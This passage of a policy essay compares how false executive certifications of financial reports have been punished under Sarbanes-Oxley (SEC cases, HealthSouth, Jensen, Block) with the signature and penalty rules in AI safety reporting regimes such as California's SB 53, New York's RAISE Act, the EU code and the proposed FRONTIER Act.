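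Canada comes closer to a real test. Its securities regulators began requiring chief executives and finance chiefs to certify reports in 2004, and decided in 2006 not to make auditors examine internal controls as well. Between August 2002 and early 2004, US executives were certifying reports while most Canadian executives were not. If certification works, accounts should have improved first in the US and then in Canada, and the Canadian improvement could not have come from a section 404 audit. Researchers would have to exclude Canadian companies with US listings, including many of the largest, because they fell under the American rules. The effect of certification would still be hard to isolate, because Canada introduced new rules on audit committees and the oversight of auditors at the same time.

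## How false certifications have been punished

If certification works partly by threatening executives, its effect should depend on whether the authorities punish false certifications. They rarely punish false certification alone. When the SEC brings a false-certification claim, it nearly always brings a fraud claim too, and prosecutors have seldom charged executives with the crime in section 906. This could mean that the provisions have little effect, or that they deter so well that there are few cases to bring.

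### The SEC's cases under section 302

Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, made the first study of how the SEC enforces the certification rule. In a summary of the study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle*, they report that from 2020 to 2024 the SEC accused chief executives or finance chiefs of breaking the rule in fewer than two dozen actions. It brought 784 actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone, and 583 in fiscal 2024. They also found that:

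- The SEC has never brought a case based only on a careless certification.
- It has apparently brought just one based only on a knowingly false certification, in more than 20 years.
- It has settled many certification claims that alleged carelessness, but if the officer fights the case, it adds a claim of fraud.
- Its targets usually run small listed companies. Cases against the chief executives and finance chiefs of S&P 500 companies are almost non-existent.

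Certification cases look rarer than they are when compared with all SEC actions, because most of those actions have nothing to do with company accounts. JD Supra's *What Public Companies Should Know as SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Actions Witness Significant Drop* counts 83 accounting and auditing enforcement releases in 2023 and 45 in fiscal 2024. Steinberg and Steinberg's figure works out to fewer than five cases a year, or at most about 6% of the 2023 total and 11% of the 2024 total. Some of those releases concern auditors, who don't sign executive certifications, so the share among cases against company officers is probably higher.

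There have been no cases about carelessness, even though Steinberg and Steinberg read the rule as covering negligent officers as well as dishonest ones. They call negligence cases "low hanging fruit" that the SEC has deliberately left alone. An honest mistake about the accounts would still be hard to punish, because officers certify the accounts "based on my knowledge". An officer who never evaluated the controls would be much easier to punish.

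Zito found that in the first five years of certification, the SEC showed little interest in certifications that were merely inaccurate. Several of the cases he lists involved backdated stock options at companies such as Brocade and Mercury Interactive. Executives pretended that the company had granted the options on an earlier day, when the share price was lower. The SEC would have sued over that conduct even without the certifications, and Zito described the certification claims as "piled on".

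The focus on small companies has at least two innocent explanations. Small companies restate their accounts more often, and their chief executives work closer to the books, so the SEC can more easily show what they knew. Steinberg and Steinberg think the SEC is also generally reluctant to hold the heads of large companies responsible for neglect. They point out that it rarely uses its separate power to pursue executives as the people who control a company that broke the law.

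Penalties in settled cases can be small. Posner, a lawyer who writes about SEC rules, describes a case over disclosure failures at Kiromic, a biotechnology company. The former chief executive agreed to pay $125,000 and the former finance chief $20,000, while the company, which had reported itself, paid nothing. A $20,000 penalty would hardly deter an executive who stood to gain millions from a false report, although the damage to the executive's career could be a far greater loss.

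### *SEC v. Jensen*: does a false certification break the rule?

Until 2016 it was unclear whether the SEC's rule prohibited false certifications. The rule requires each periodic report to include a certification from each of the two officers. On a literal reading, an officer who signs the form complies, even if the form is untrue.

The question reached a federal appeals court in a case about Basin Water, a California company that made equipment for treating groundwater. The SEC sued its former chief executive, Peter Jensen, and former finance chief, Thomas Tekulve, for fraud and false certification, alleging that they had reported millions of dollars of revenue in 2006 and 2007 that the company had not earned. Because Basin had restated its accounts, the SEC also asked the court under section 304 to make them repay bonuses and profits from selling shares. A trial judge heard the case without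 a jury and ruled for the two men on every claim.

In August 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, overturned that judgment. It made three rulings:

- The certification rule applies to officers who certify false or misleading statements, as well as to those who fail to certify. Officers do not satisfy it by signing without a sufficient basis for believing that the certification is accurate.
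- The SEC can demand repayment under section 304 even if the misconduct behind the restatement was not the officers' own.
- The SEC was entitled to a jury, so the case had to go back for another trial.

The ruling on certification seems clearly right. Under the opposite reading, an officer would have violated section 302 by refusing to sign but not by lying in the certification. The phrase about a sufficient basis also gives some support to Steinberg and Steinberg's view that the SEC could sue careless officers. In practice, the decision confirmed a power that the SEC already claimed and has used sparingly since.

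Section 906 sets no penalty for officers who submit no certification at all. In a December 2002 letter, the Justice Department confirmed that prosecutors could use existing criminal laws against executives who failed to certify. Biden (2003) placed the letter in the Congressional Record in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*.

### HealthSouth

The first big test of the criminal provision came from HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Birmingham, Alabama. In *United States of America v. Weston L. Smith*, the U.S. Department of Justice charged the company's finance chief from August 2001 to August 2002. It alleged that senior officers compared HealthSouth's true results each quarter with what Wall Street analysts expected, called the difference the "gap" or the "hole", and told the accounting staff to fill it. The staff who met to invent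 the entries called themselves the "family", and the entries were known as "dirt".

HealthSouth's staff made many of the false entries in an account for contractual adjustments, which estimates how much of patients' bills insurers will not pay. Suppose a hospital bills $1,000 and expects to receive $600. It should record an adjustment of $400 and revenue of $600. If it records an adjustment of only $350, it reports $50 of revenue that it does not expect to collect. Because the books had to balance, the staff also invented an equal amount of assets. They spread the false assets unevenly across many hospitals and kept additions to property and equipment below the size that auditors usually questioned. By mid-2002, the balance sheet included about $1 billion of property and equipment and more than $300 million of cash that did not exist.

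Section 906 took effect on 30 July 2002, and HealthSouth's next quarterly report was due two weeks later. The charges allege that Smith and the senior officers met to discuss the need for him to sign a false certification, and that he and the chief executive agreed to sign. They signed on 14 August, the same day many other large companies submitted their sworn statements. Investors could not have distinguished their certification from the honest ones. Smith stopped being finance chief that month, and the company filed another false certification in November.

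The scheme collapsed in March 2003, when the SEC sued HealthSouth and its founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy. Prosecutors eventually charged all five people who had been finance chief, according to AAPC's *HealthSouth Watch Feds Five for Five on HealthSouth CFOs*. The first, Aaron Beam, had left years before anyone had to certify financial reports, so prosecutors charged him with bank fraud. Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy, false certification and filing a false report. A judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison. He also agreed to pay the SEC about $6.9 million and never to run a public company again.

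Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the Act. The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005) records that prosecutors began with 85 counts in November 2003 and cut them to 58 in September 2004. The jury considered 36, one of them for false certification. All five former finance chiefs testified against him. He did not testify, and his lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had run the fraud and hidden it from him. On 28 June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation and the replacement of a sick juror, the jury acquitted him on every count.

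Some lawyers saw the verdict as a failure of the Act, and one told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Act was weaker than Congress had intended. In the *Los Angeles Times* article *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005), the law professor John Coffee pointed out that the certification count was "one out of 36 counts" and blamed the acquittal mainly on Scrushy's popularity in Birmingham. The certification count was never likely to succeed without the fraud counts, because both required the jury to believe that Scrushy knew the accounts were false.

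The verdict also doesn't show that he was innocent of the fraud. The lead prosecutor told CNN/Money (2005) that the government had failed to prove Scrushy acted wilfully, which it had to do beyond reasonable doubt. In 2009 an Alabama judge hearing a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof is lower, held Scrushy responsible and ordered him to pay $2.88 billion.

The HealthSouth case shows why it can be hard to convict an executive of false certification when the law requires proof that he knew the accounts were false. Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but the evidence that he knew they were false came largely from witnesses who had themselves pleaded guilty. A jury that thought he had ignored obvious warnings, but was not sure he knew the accounts were false, could have convicted him only under a law against reckless certification.

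### Why prosecutors prefer to charge fraud

Certification has featured in some successful prosecutions since then. Brian Block was finance chief of American Realty Capital Partners, a property company that reported a measure of cash flow called adjusted funds from operations. An employee told him that the company had overstated this figure for the first quarter of 2014, reporting $0.26 a share instead of $0.23. A correct second-quarter figure would have exposed the error. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Former Chief Financial Officer Of American Realty Capital Partners Sentenced For Accounting Fraud* that Block and two colleagues typed invented numbers into a spreadsheet the day before the company filed its report. He then signed both certifications. A jury convicted him in 2017, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

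The false figure, adjusted funds from operations, was not part of the standard accounts because US accounting standards do not define it. Prosecutors could still prove it was false because the company had a method for calculating it and Block's numbers did not match the ledger. An executive who had merely chosen a generous method would have been much harder to convict.

Block's case was also a fraud case, and prosecutors have several reasons for relying on fraud charges. They can charge everyone who took part in a fraud, while section 906 applies mainly to the two officers who sign. Fraud charges can also cover a whole scheme, including press releases and other statements that nobody had to certify. And prosecutors gain little by charging false certification, which one defence lawyer, speaking of the Scrushy trial in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*,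 called "just another variation on the basic charge" of fraud.

Akin Gump's *Department of Justice has a big new stick* (2007) explains why prosecutors had also avoided the Act's new securities fraud offence, which carries a maximum sentence of 25 years. An untested law gives the defence new arguments, and federal sentencing guidelines treat convictions under the various fraud laws alike. Prosecutors may have thought that a maximum five years longer than that for wire fraud was not worth the risk. The same reasoning applies more strongly to section 906, whose 20-year maximum is no longer than wire fraud's.

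Extra charges can also confuse a jury. The Scrushy jurors had to complete a 37-page verdict form, and a lawyer interviewed by The New York Sun thought prosecutors would learn to bring fewer charges. A prosecutor who does so will probably drop the certification count before the fraud counts.

Certification is more useful as evidence. It records when an officer vouched for a particular report, so prosecutors can compare what the officer certified with what the officer had been told by then. The statements about controls and fraud are especially useful because they concern the officer's own conduct. Block, for example, certified that he had told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud involving management, but he was taking part in such a fraud and had told neither.

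A signature alone proves very little about what an executive knew, as the NDC Health and Watchguard rulings showed. A second federal appeals court took the same view in 2007, in a suit against Integrated Electrical Services. Zito reports that the investors lost partly because they had not explained how the statements about controls related to the company's accounting errors. In 2006, a court in Oregon allowed a suit against Lattice Semiconductor to continue because the investors combined the certifications with other evidence. Juries can also convict executives without certifications. One convicted WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers, who claimed ignorance, three months before another acquitted Scrushy.

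### Fewer cases since 2025

Enforcement has weakened since the period Steinberg and Steinberg studied. The SEC began 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, down from 31 in 2024 and the fewest in nine years, according to Slack-Jorgensen (2026), *SEC and PCAOB Enforcement Actions Drop Sharply in 2025*. JD Supra's count of releases, which uses fiscal years and a broader definition, fell less steeply, from 45 to 37.

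SEC enforcement usually falls when a new administration takes over, but the drop in 2025 was unusually large. JD Supra's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* compares the last three SEC chairs from their swearing-in to the end of that year, about eight months each. The SEC began 17 actions under Jay Clayton in 2017, 30 under Gary Gensler in 2021 and four under Paul Atkins in 2025.

Atkins has long argued that fining companies hurts their shareholders and deters little. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure* reports that penalties on companies in fiscal 2025 were the lowest since 2012, and predicts that the SEC will concentrate on individuals instead. That could lead to more certification cases, since certification makes individuals responsible, but so far the SEC seems to be pursuing individuals for lying. Seven accounting and disclosure cases that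 it brought after January 2025 all alleged intentional deception, and six used fraud provisions that require proof of intent. The SEC now looks even less likely to sue an officer for signing carelessly.

### Is the provision idle, or does it deter?

The small number of cases could mean that the certification requirement is working. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) found that 92% of the companies it surveyed had a formal system of sub-certifications. Companies with such a system may have been more likely to respond, but no law requires one, so its use shows that many companies take the duty seriously. They might do so because their executives fear prosecution, or because their lawyers and auditors recommend it.

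HealthSouth offers some more direct evidence. In a talk to students reported in The Observer's *Former HealthSouth whistleblower addresses ethics* (2014), Smith said that the Act was one of his main reasons for leaving the company and refusing to continue the fraud. CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reports that lower-level staff balked in mid-2002, as the new law put pressure on the scheme. Smith had an obvious interest in presenting himself this way, and he had signed a false certification before he left. But if both accounts are right, the law helped break up the conspiracy by frightening people the conspirators relied on, though it did not stop the two officers from signing false certifications.

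The argument against deterrence is that false reports have been common. The Center for Audit Quality's count for 2013 to 2022 averages about 580 restatements a year, of which about 17 involved fraud. Officers had certified most of the restated reports. Up to five certification cases a year is not a tiny number compared with 17 known frauds, although the periods differ and many frauds are never discovered. The other 560 or so restatements a year were mostly due to honest errors. Some of them probably involved an officer who had signed without taking reasonable care, but the SEC has never brought a case on that basis alone.

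Whether the certification rules add anything to fraud law probably depends on whether the officer was dishonest or careless. Sections 302 and 906 mostly duplicate fraud law when the officer was dishonest. Madigan raised this possibility in *SOX* when he asked whether the Act was flawed or prosecutors simply didn't need it. Section 302 could add something to fraud law when the officer was merely careless, but it appears to go unused in those cases.

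Cases against top executives are also rare outside certification. Buell (2024), in *Limits of Individual Prosecutions*, quotes Senator Edward Kaufman, who asked at a hearing after the 2008 financial crisis why prosecutors had charged so few senior people on Wall Street. *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley Teeth* (2012), a law firm's article, offers one answer. After a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers in 2009, the government began to doubt that it could persuade jurors that complicated financial conduct was criminal. That doubt would discourage a certification charge as much as any other.

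The most direct evidence for deciding between the two readings would come from the SEC's files. Investigators could take a random sample of restatements, check what the officers had been told before they signed, and count how many had ignored a warning. A high number would mean that the SEC was not pursuing good cases, while a low number would fit deterrence, especially if officers had ignored warnings more often before 2002.

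Researchers could also look for another event like the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which exposed many companies to closer scrutiny at once. In 2024 the SEC shut down the audit firm BF Borgers, and its hundreds of small listed clients needed new auditors. If certification deters fraud, the new auditors should find less of it than Andersen's successors did. But companies that chose a bad auditor may have been less honest than others, so a high rate of fraud would be hard to interpret.

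The fall in enforcement since 2025 may be the best test of whether SEC cases were holding down false reporting. If they were, false reporting should now increase, especially at small companies, because the SEC hardly ever used the rule against large ones. Fraud often takes years to discover, so the results will not be clear for some time. Researchers will also need a measure that doesn't depend on the SEC, such as errors found by new auditors, because a regulator that investigates less will find less fraud even if there is more of it.

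## Who signs AI developers' reports today, and what stands behind the signature

California law, New York law and the European Union's code of practice don't require a chief executive to certify an AI developer's safety reports, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, wouldn't either. In each case the report is the company's own statement, and the company pays any fine for a false one. The bill would instead require signatures from the outsiders who check the developer. Executives at some AI developers already certify reports under Sarbanes-Oxley because their companies have listed shares.

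### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it,
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of those risks,
- send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, and
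- report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law does not require developers to report training compute or research acceleration in any of these documents, though they can choose to include either figure in a risk assessment.

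The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about these risks or how the developer manages them. This rule covers blog posts and interviews as well as formal reports. It exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer can break the rule through carelessness. If a developer announced that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, and sincerely believed this but had barely tested for it, the statement would be in good faith but probably not reasonable. The SEC, by contrast, has never brought a certification case over carelessness alone.

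The penalty is small, though. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The law also forbids smaller developers to make false statements, but it sets this penalty only for large ones.

Suppose a large developer would lose $100 million by delaying a model for a month to fix a problem that its report conceals. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. Damage to the company's reputation might, but its executives face no personal penalty under this law.

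SB 53 does more to get bad news to executives. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, and must share those reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The law also forbids retaliation. WorldCom's accountants had no such way to bypass the finance chief. If California ever required a signature, these reports would help prove what the signer had known. But the channel is only for employees who assess or manage the risk of safety incidents. An engineer who knew that a compute figure was wrong would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

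New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The amendments copy most of California's wording, including the rule on false statements (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and private citizens cannot sue under the act.

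Large developers must also file a disclosure statement in New York that names their main owners and a contact person. The state can charge a developer that files false information $1,000 for each day the developer fails to correct it. The contact person must handle the state's questions but does not vouch for the answers.

New York might be able to require a signature without a new law. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. It can prescribe the form of the disclosure statement and consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The simplest step would be to have an executive attest to the disclosure statement. Requiring the same for safety reports would depend on a broader reading of the office's powers, and a developer might challenge it in court.

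### The European code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs up sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework. Before an EU release of one of the most capable models, it also sends a report on why it considers the risks acceptable. The code calls for companies to assign responsibility for these risks, including among their top managers, but it does not require any of those managers to certify the report.

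The EU's fines are much larger than those in the American states. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking its duties under the AI Act or giving a misleading answer to a request for information. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million. If it expected a one-in-five chance of that fine, the expected penalty would be $120 million, more than the $100 million it would save by concealing the problem. But the company pays the fine, so an executive who expects to leave before the Commission acts may give it little weight.

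### The FRONTIER Act bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model, much as California does, but nobody would have to sign it. The developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or give a false impression in the report about anything the bill requires the report to cover. The bill has the same good-faith exception as California's law, but the exception adds little, because a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can hardly be making it in good faith.

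The word "knowingly" matters more, because a careless falsehood that broke California's rule would not break this one. The bill would also override the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill is aimed at. Congress would therefore replace a stricter rule on false statements with a weaker one, although the fines could be higher. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts separately. If a court treated a false report as a continuing violation for as long as it stayed online, the fine for 90 days could reach $90 million.

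The bill's signature requirements apply to outsiders. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own framework. The lead auditor would sign the report to certify the results. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. But the bill does not expressly stop the auditor from also selling consulting services to the developer, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron.

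The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework and other safeguards were good enough, and not only whether the developer had followed them. The process would work like this:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends an assessment to the developer and to a new Under Secretary at the Department of Commerce. Its lead partner certifies that the assessment is accurate and omits nothing material, that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that it followed the regulations.
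2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will fix any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the lead partner signs an opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer sends the Under Secretary a report that summarises the findings and includes the verifier's opinion.

The partner's certification omits the qualifier "based on my knowledge", so on paper the partner promises more than a chief executive does under section 302. Nobody at the developer has to sign, but the developer can owe up to $1 million a day for a material misstatement or omission in its final report, and the bill does not require proof that it was deliberate.

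The rest of the bill doesn't require the developer's officers to certify anything either. The auditor has to assess whether the company has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out its framework, and the company has to register contact people. Under the bill, executives could go to prison only for wilfully breaking an emergency order that restricts a dangerous model, or for directing someone else to do so. The maximum is 10 years, the same as for the lesser offence under section 906. An executive who knowingly lied in a report to the Under Secretary might also be prosecuted under the existing law on false statements to the federal government.

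This is almost the reverse of how company accounts work, where executives vouch for their own figures and the auditor gives an opinion on them. Under the bill, an outsider would certify an assessment that depended heavily on information from people who had certified nothing. If that information was false, the verifier's partner would have signed an inaccurate report, while the chief executive could truthfully say that nobody had asked him to vouch for the information. Financial auditors deal with this partly by requiring written assurances from managers. A verifier could demand the same before signing, though the bill does not require this.

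| Regime | Who signs for the developer | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Nobody | Up to $1 million; carelessness can be enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; carelessness can be enough |
| EU code of practice, backed by the AI Act | Nobody | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; negligence is enough |
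| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Nobody, but outside auditors and verifiers sign their own reports | Up to $1 million a day; for model reports, only if the developer knew |

### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. The accord was a promise rather than a certification. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

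They agreed that companies with frontier models should have internal controls over what the models can do and how they behave, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. This closely resembles the system Sarbanes-Oxley created for company accounts, but lacks the executive certification. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

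A promise without a penalty can still change behaviour, as it did in Davidson and Stevens's investment game. But the managers in that game decided before every round whether to certify, and the investors saw each decision. The AI executives signed once, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they are keeping their promise.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed some with the administration in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.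 They may also start before there is much to audit against, since the minimum standards aren't due until a month after the deadline for hiring them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves open who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent and how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm testing controls it helped to design. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who may audit, but Andersen's record at Enron supports her point.

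An executive who signs off on such an audit could face consequences under other laws. If a company publicly claimed to have passed an independent audit that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against it. If the company is listed, its investors could also sue it.

### Proposals to make AI executives certify

California came close to requiring a signature in 2024, before *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* proposed one. Under a draft in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual certification under penalty of perjury. A new state Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the certification reports and published a summary of its findings.

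Lawmakers later dropped the new division and the threat of perjury. The final bill would have required the officer to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General. The statement had to describe how the officer had checked the company's compliance, including the material reviewed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models.

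The requirement that signers describe how they checked the report is a good idea, and section 302 has no equivalent. Under such a requirement, the chief executive of CKP, who allegedly signed without reading the report, would have had to invent a list of what he had read, and a false list would be easy to disprove. But lawyers would probably draw up very long lists of documents that the officer had only skimmed.

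SB 53, the successor to this bill, has no signature requirement. An earlier version required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to a California Assembly analysis, the audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law, enacted in 2025, has no audit requirement either, but it keeps the published reports and a modest fine.

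### Certification outside accounting: Facebook and cybersecurity

Regulators have already made executives certify things that no accounting standard covers. In July 2019 the FTC announced a settlement with Facebook, now Meta, over claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order. Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted a new 20-year order. The new order requires Mark Zuckerberg and the company's privacy compliance officers each to certify every quarter that its privacy programme meets the order's requirements, and every year that the company is complying with the order as a whole. They face personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

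The order also required an independent assessor to examine the privacy programme every two years, and an independent privacy committee on the board. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had not fully complied, and that the assessor had found gaps in the programme serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. These gaps existed while executives were supposed to be certifying the programme every quarter. The assessor was therefore more useful than the signatures for finding problems, although the signatures may have prevented others. The FTC proposed tighter restrictions on the company but did not charge Zuckerberg with false certification. This resembles the SEC's reluctance to pursue the heads of large companies.

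New York's Department of Financial Services has used certification more routinely. Under its cybersecurity rules, in force since 2017, the banks, insurers and other financial companies it supervises certify their compliance every year. Since a 2023 amendment, the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign. They must either certify that the company materially complied with the rules during the previous year, or acknowledge that it did not, identify the rules it broke and say when it will fix the problems. The company must have enough data and documents to support a certification, and must keep them for five years.

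It is easier for officers to be honest if they can sign a separate statement when the company has fallen short, as the cybersecurity rules and the SEC's order of June 2002 allow. Under section 302, an officer who finds a problem can disclose it in the report but still has to sign the standard form. A separate statement would suit AI developers whose controls are still new, because an executive could admit that the controls don't work yet without lying or refusing to sign.

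The department has also punished inaccurate certifications without having to prove fraud. In 2021 National Securities Corporation agreed to a $3 million settlement, partly because it had certified its compliance for 2019 without having fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The company paid, not the person who signed. But the case shows that a regulator can enforce a certification against a careless company if the rules are specific, because an inspector can check whether a system requires a second proof of identity.

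An AI executive who certified compliance with a safety framework would be in a different position, because developers write their own frameworks. A vague framework would be easy to comply with, so requiring a signature would give companies a reason to make theirs vaguer. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements.

Both examples concern compliance with a programme or a set of rules, and neither asks an executive to vouch for a figure, so they are better models for certifying the process behind a compute or acceleration figure than the figure itself. They also suggest two ways to introduce certification without an AI version of Sarbanes-Oxley. A regulator could demand it in a settlement with a developer that had broken the law, as the FTC did, or the New York department could adapt the form it already uses. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it might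 rule out the second option, because it would stop states from placing new duties on developers over what they disclose about catastrophic risk.

### Developers that already file certified reports

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia file periodic reports with the SEC, so their chief executives and chief financial officers already certify them under sections 302 and 906. Private developers don't file these reports.

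Their certifications would cover any discussion of AI research in these reports, such as a claim by Alphabet that AI had doubled the speed of its research. The two officers would vouch for the claim, as far as they knew, and for the disclosure controls behind it.

The SEC can enforce this for claims about AI. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice-ordering software to restaurants. Presto had claimed that its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but most orders still needed human help. The SEC found that the company had made misleading statements in its filings and failed to maintain disclosure controls. It imposed no fine because the company's finances were poor.

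In practice, certification covers very little of what the large developers publish about their AI research. There are three main gaps.

First, no SEC rule specifically requires a company to report its training compute or research acceleration. A company has to disclose important trends and risks to its business, but it can usually leave out a figure unless the omission makes something else in the report misleading. In a 2024 case about Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule over silence alone.

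Second, the statement has to be material to investors. A 30% error in the compute figure for one model could matter a great deal to a safety regulator but hardly at all to the shareholders of a company that earns most of its money from advertising. The same error might well be material at a company whose whole business is AI models.

Third, developers mostly discuss these subjects outside the reports that officers certify. In October 2024, for example, Pichai said on a call with investors that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code. Officers do not certify what they say on such calls or what the company publishes in a model's safety report. Fraud law still applies to these statements if they mislead investors, but nobody has to certify that the company had any controls over them.

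A regulator could close the third gap by requiring listed developers to put certain figures in their annual reports. That would be quick, because the forms, officers and penalties already exist. But it would cover private developers only if they listed their shares, and it would leave enforcement to an agency whose job is to protect investors.

### Why Anthropic's share-offering document is different

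Anthropic filed a registration statement in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its executives signed it under the Securities Act of 1933, which requires signatures from the company, the chief executive, the finance chief, the chief accounting officer and a majority of the directors. Sections 302 and 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply because they cover only periodic reports.

These signatures carry a greater risk of investor suits than a certification does. Under section 11 of the 1933 Act, people who bought the shares can sue over a material misstatement without proving that anyone lied or was reckless. The company has almost no defence. To avoid liability, officers and directors must prove that they investigated the statement reasonably and had good reason to believe it. For the audited accounts, they can rely more heavily on the auditor. Supporters of a recklessness or negligence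 standard for certification have wanted executives to have to prove that they checked, as the 1933 Act requires.

Suppose a developer stated that AI had tripled the pace of its research when the true figure was 1.5 times, and the chief executive believed the claim without asking how it was calculated. If the claim appeared in an annual report, his certification of accuracy would not be false, and investors would have to prove that he was at least severely reckless. If it appeared in the registration statement and the shares fell when the truth came out, buyers could recover their losses from him unless he showed that he had investigated the claim reasonably, which he probably could not do.

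Forecasts and opinions are harder to judge, but they get less protection in an initial public offering. In 1995 Congress shielded many company forecasts from investor suits if they came with proper warnings, but it excluded forecasts made in initial public offerings. In a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company, the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if it omits important facts about how the company formed it. Both rules could matter for Anthropic, whose amended filing of November 2026 includes statements about how much its research is speeding up.

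The registration statement is mainly a one-time document, however. After selling shares under it, a company has to file periodic reports, and its chief executive and finance chief have to certify each one. Investors then have weaker but more regular protection. An executive would have to reconsider every quarter whether the company's claims about its research were still true.

### What a signature on an AI report would rest on

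A financial certification is useful partly because other people can test it, but the institutions that could test a certification of an AI report are new, voluntary or missing.

Auditors are the first to enter this field. The six companies have promised to hire them, and Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and a company called AIUC. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical testing of AI agents. The service tests products, not the accuracy of what a frontier developer reports about its own research. She argues that good audits will need people who understand the models as well as people who know how to test controls and evidence, but few firms are likely to have both.

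Nobody yet oversees AI auditors as the PCAOB oversees financial ones. The FRONTIER Act would come closest. Under it, the Under Secretary would license verifiers and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or failed to follow its approved plan. A verifier could also lose its licence if the models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report bad news. But the annual compliance auditors would not need a licence.

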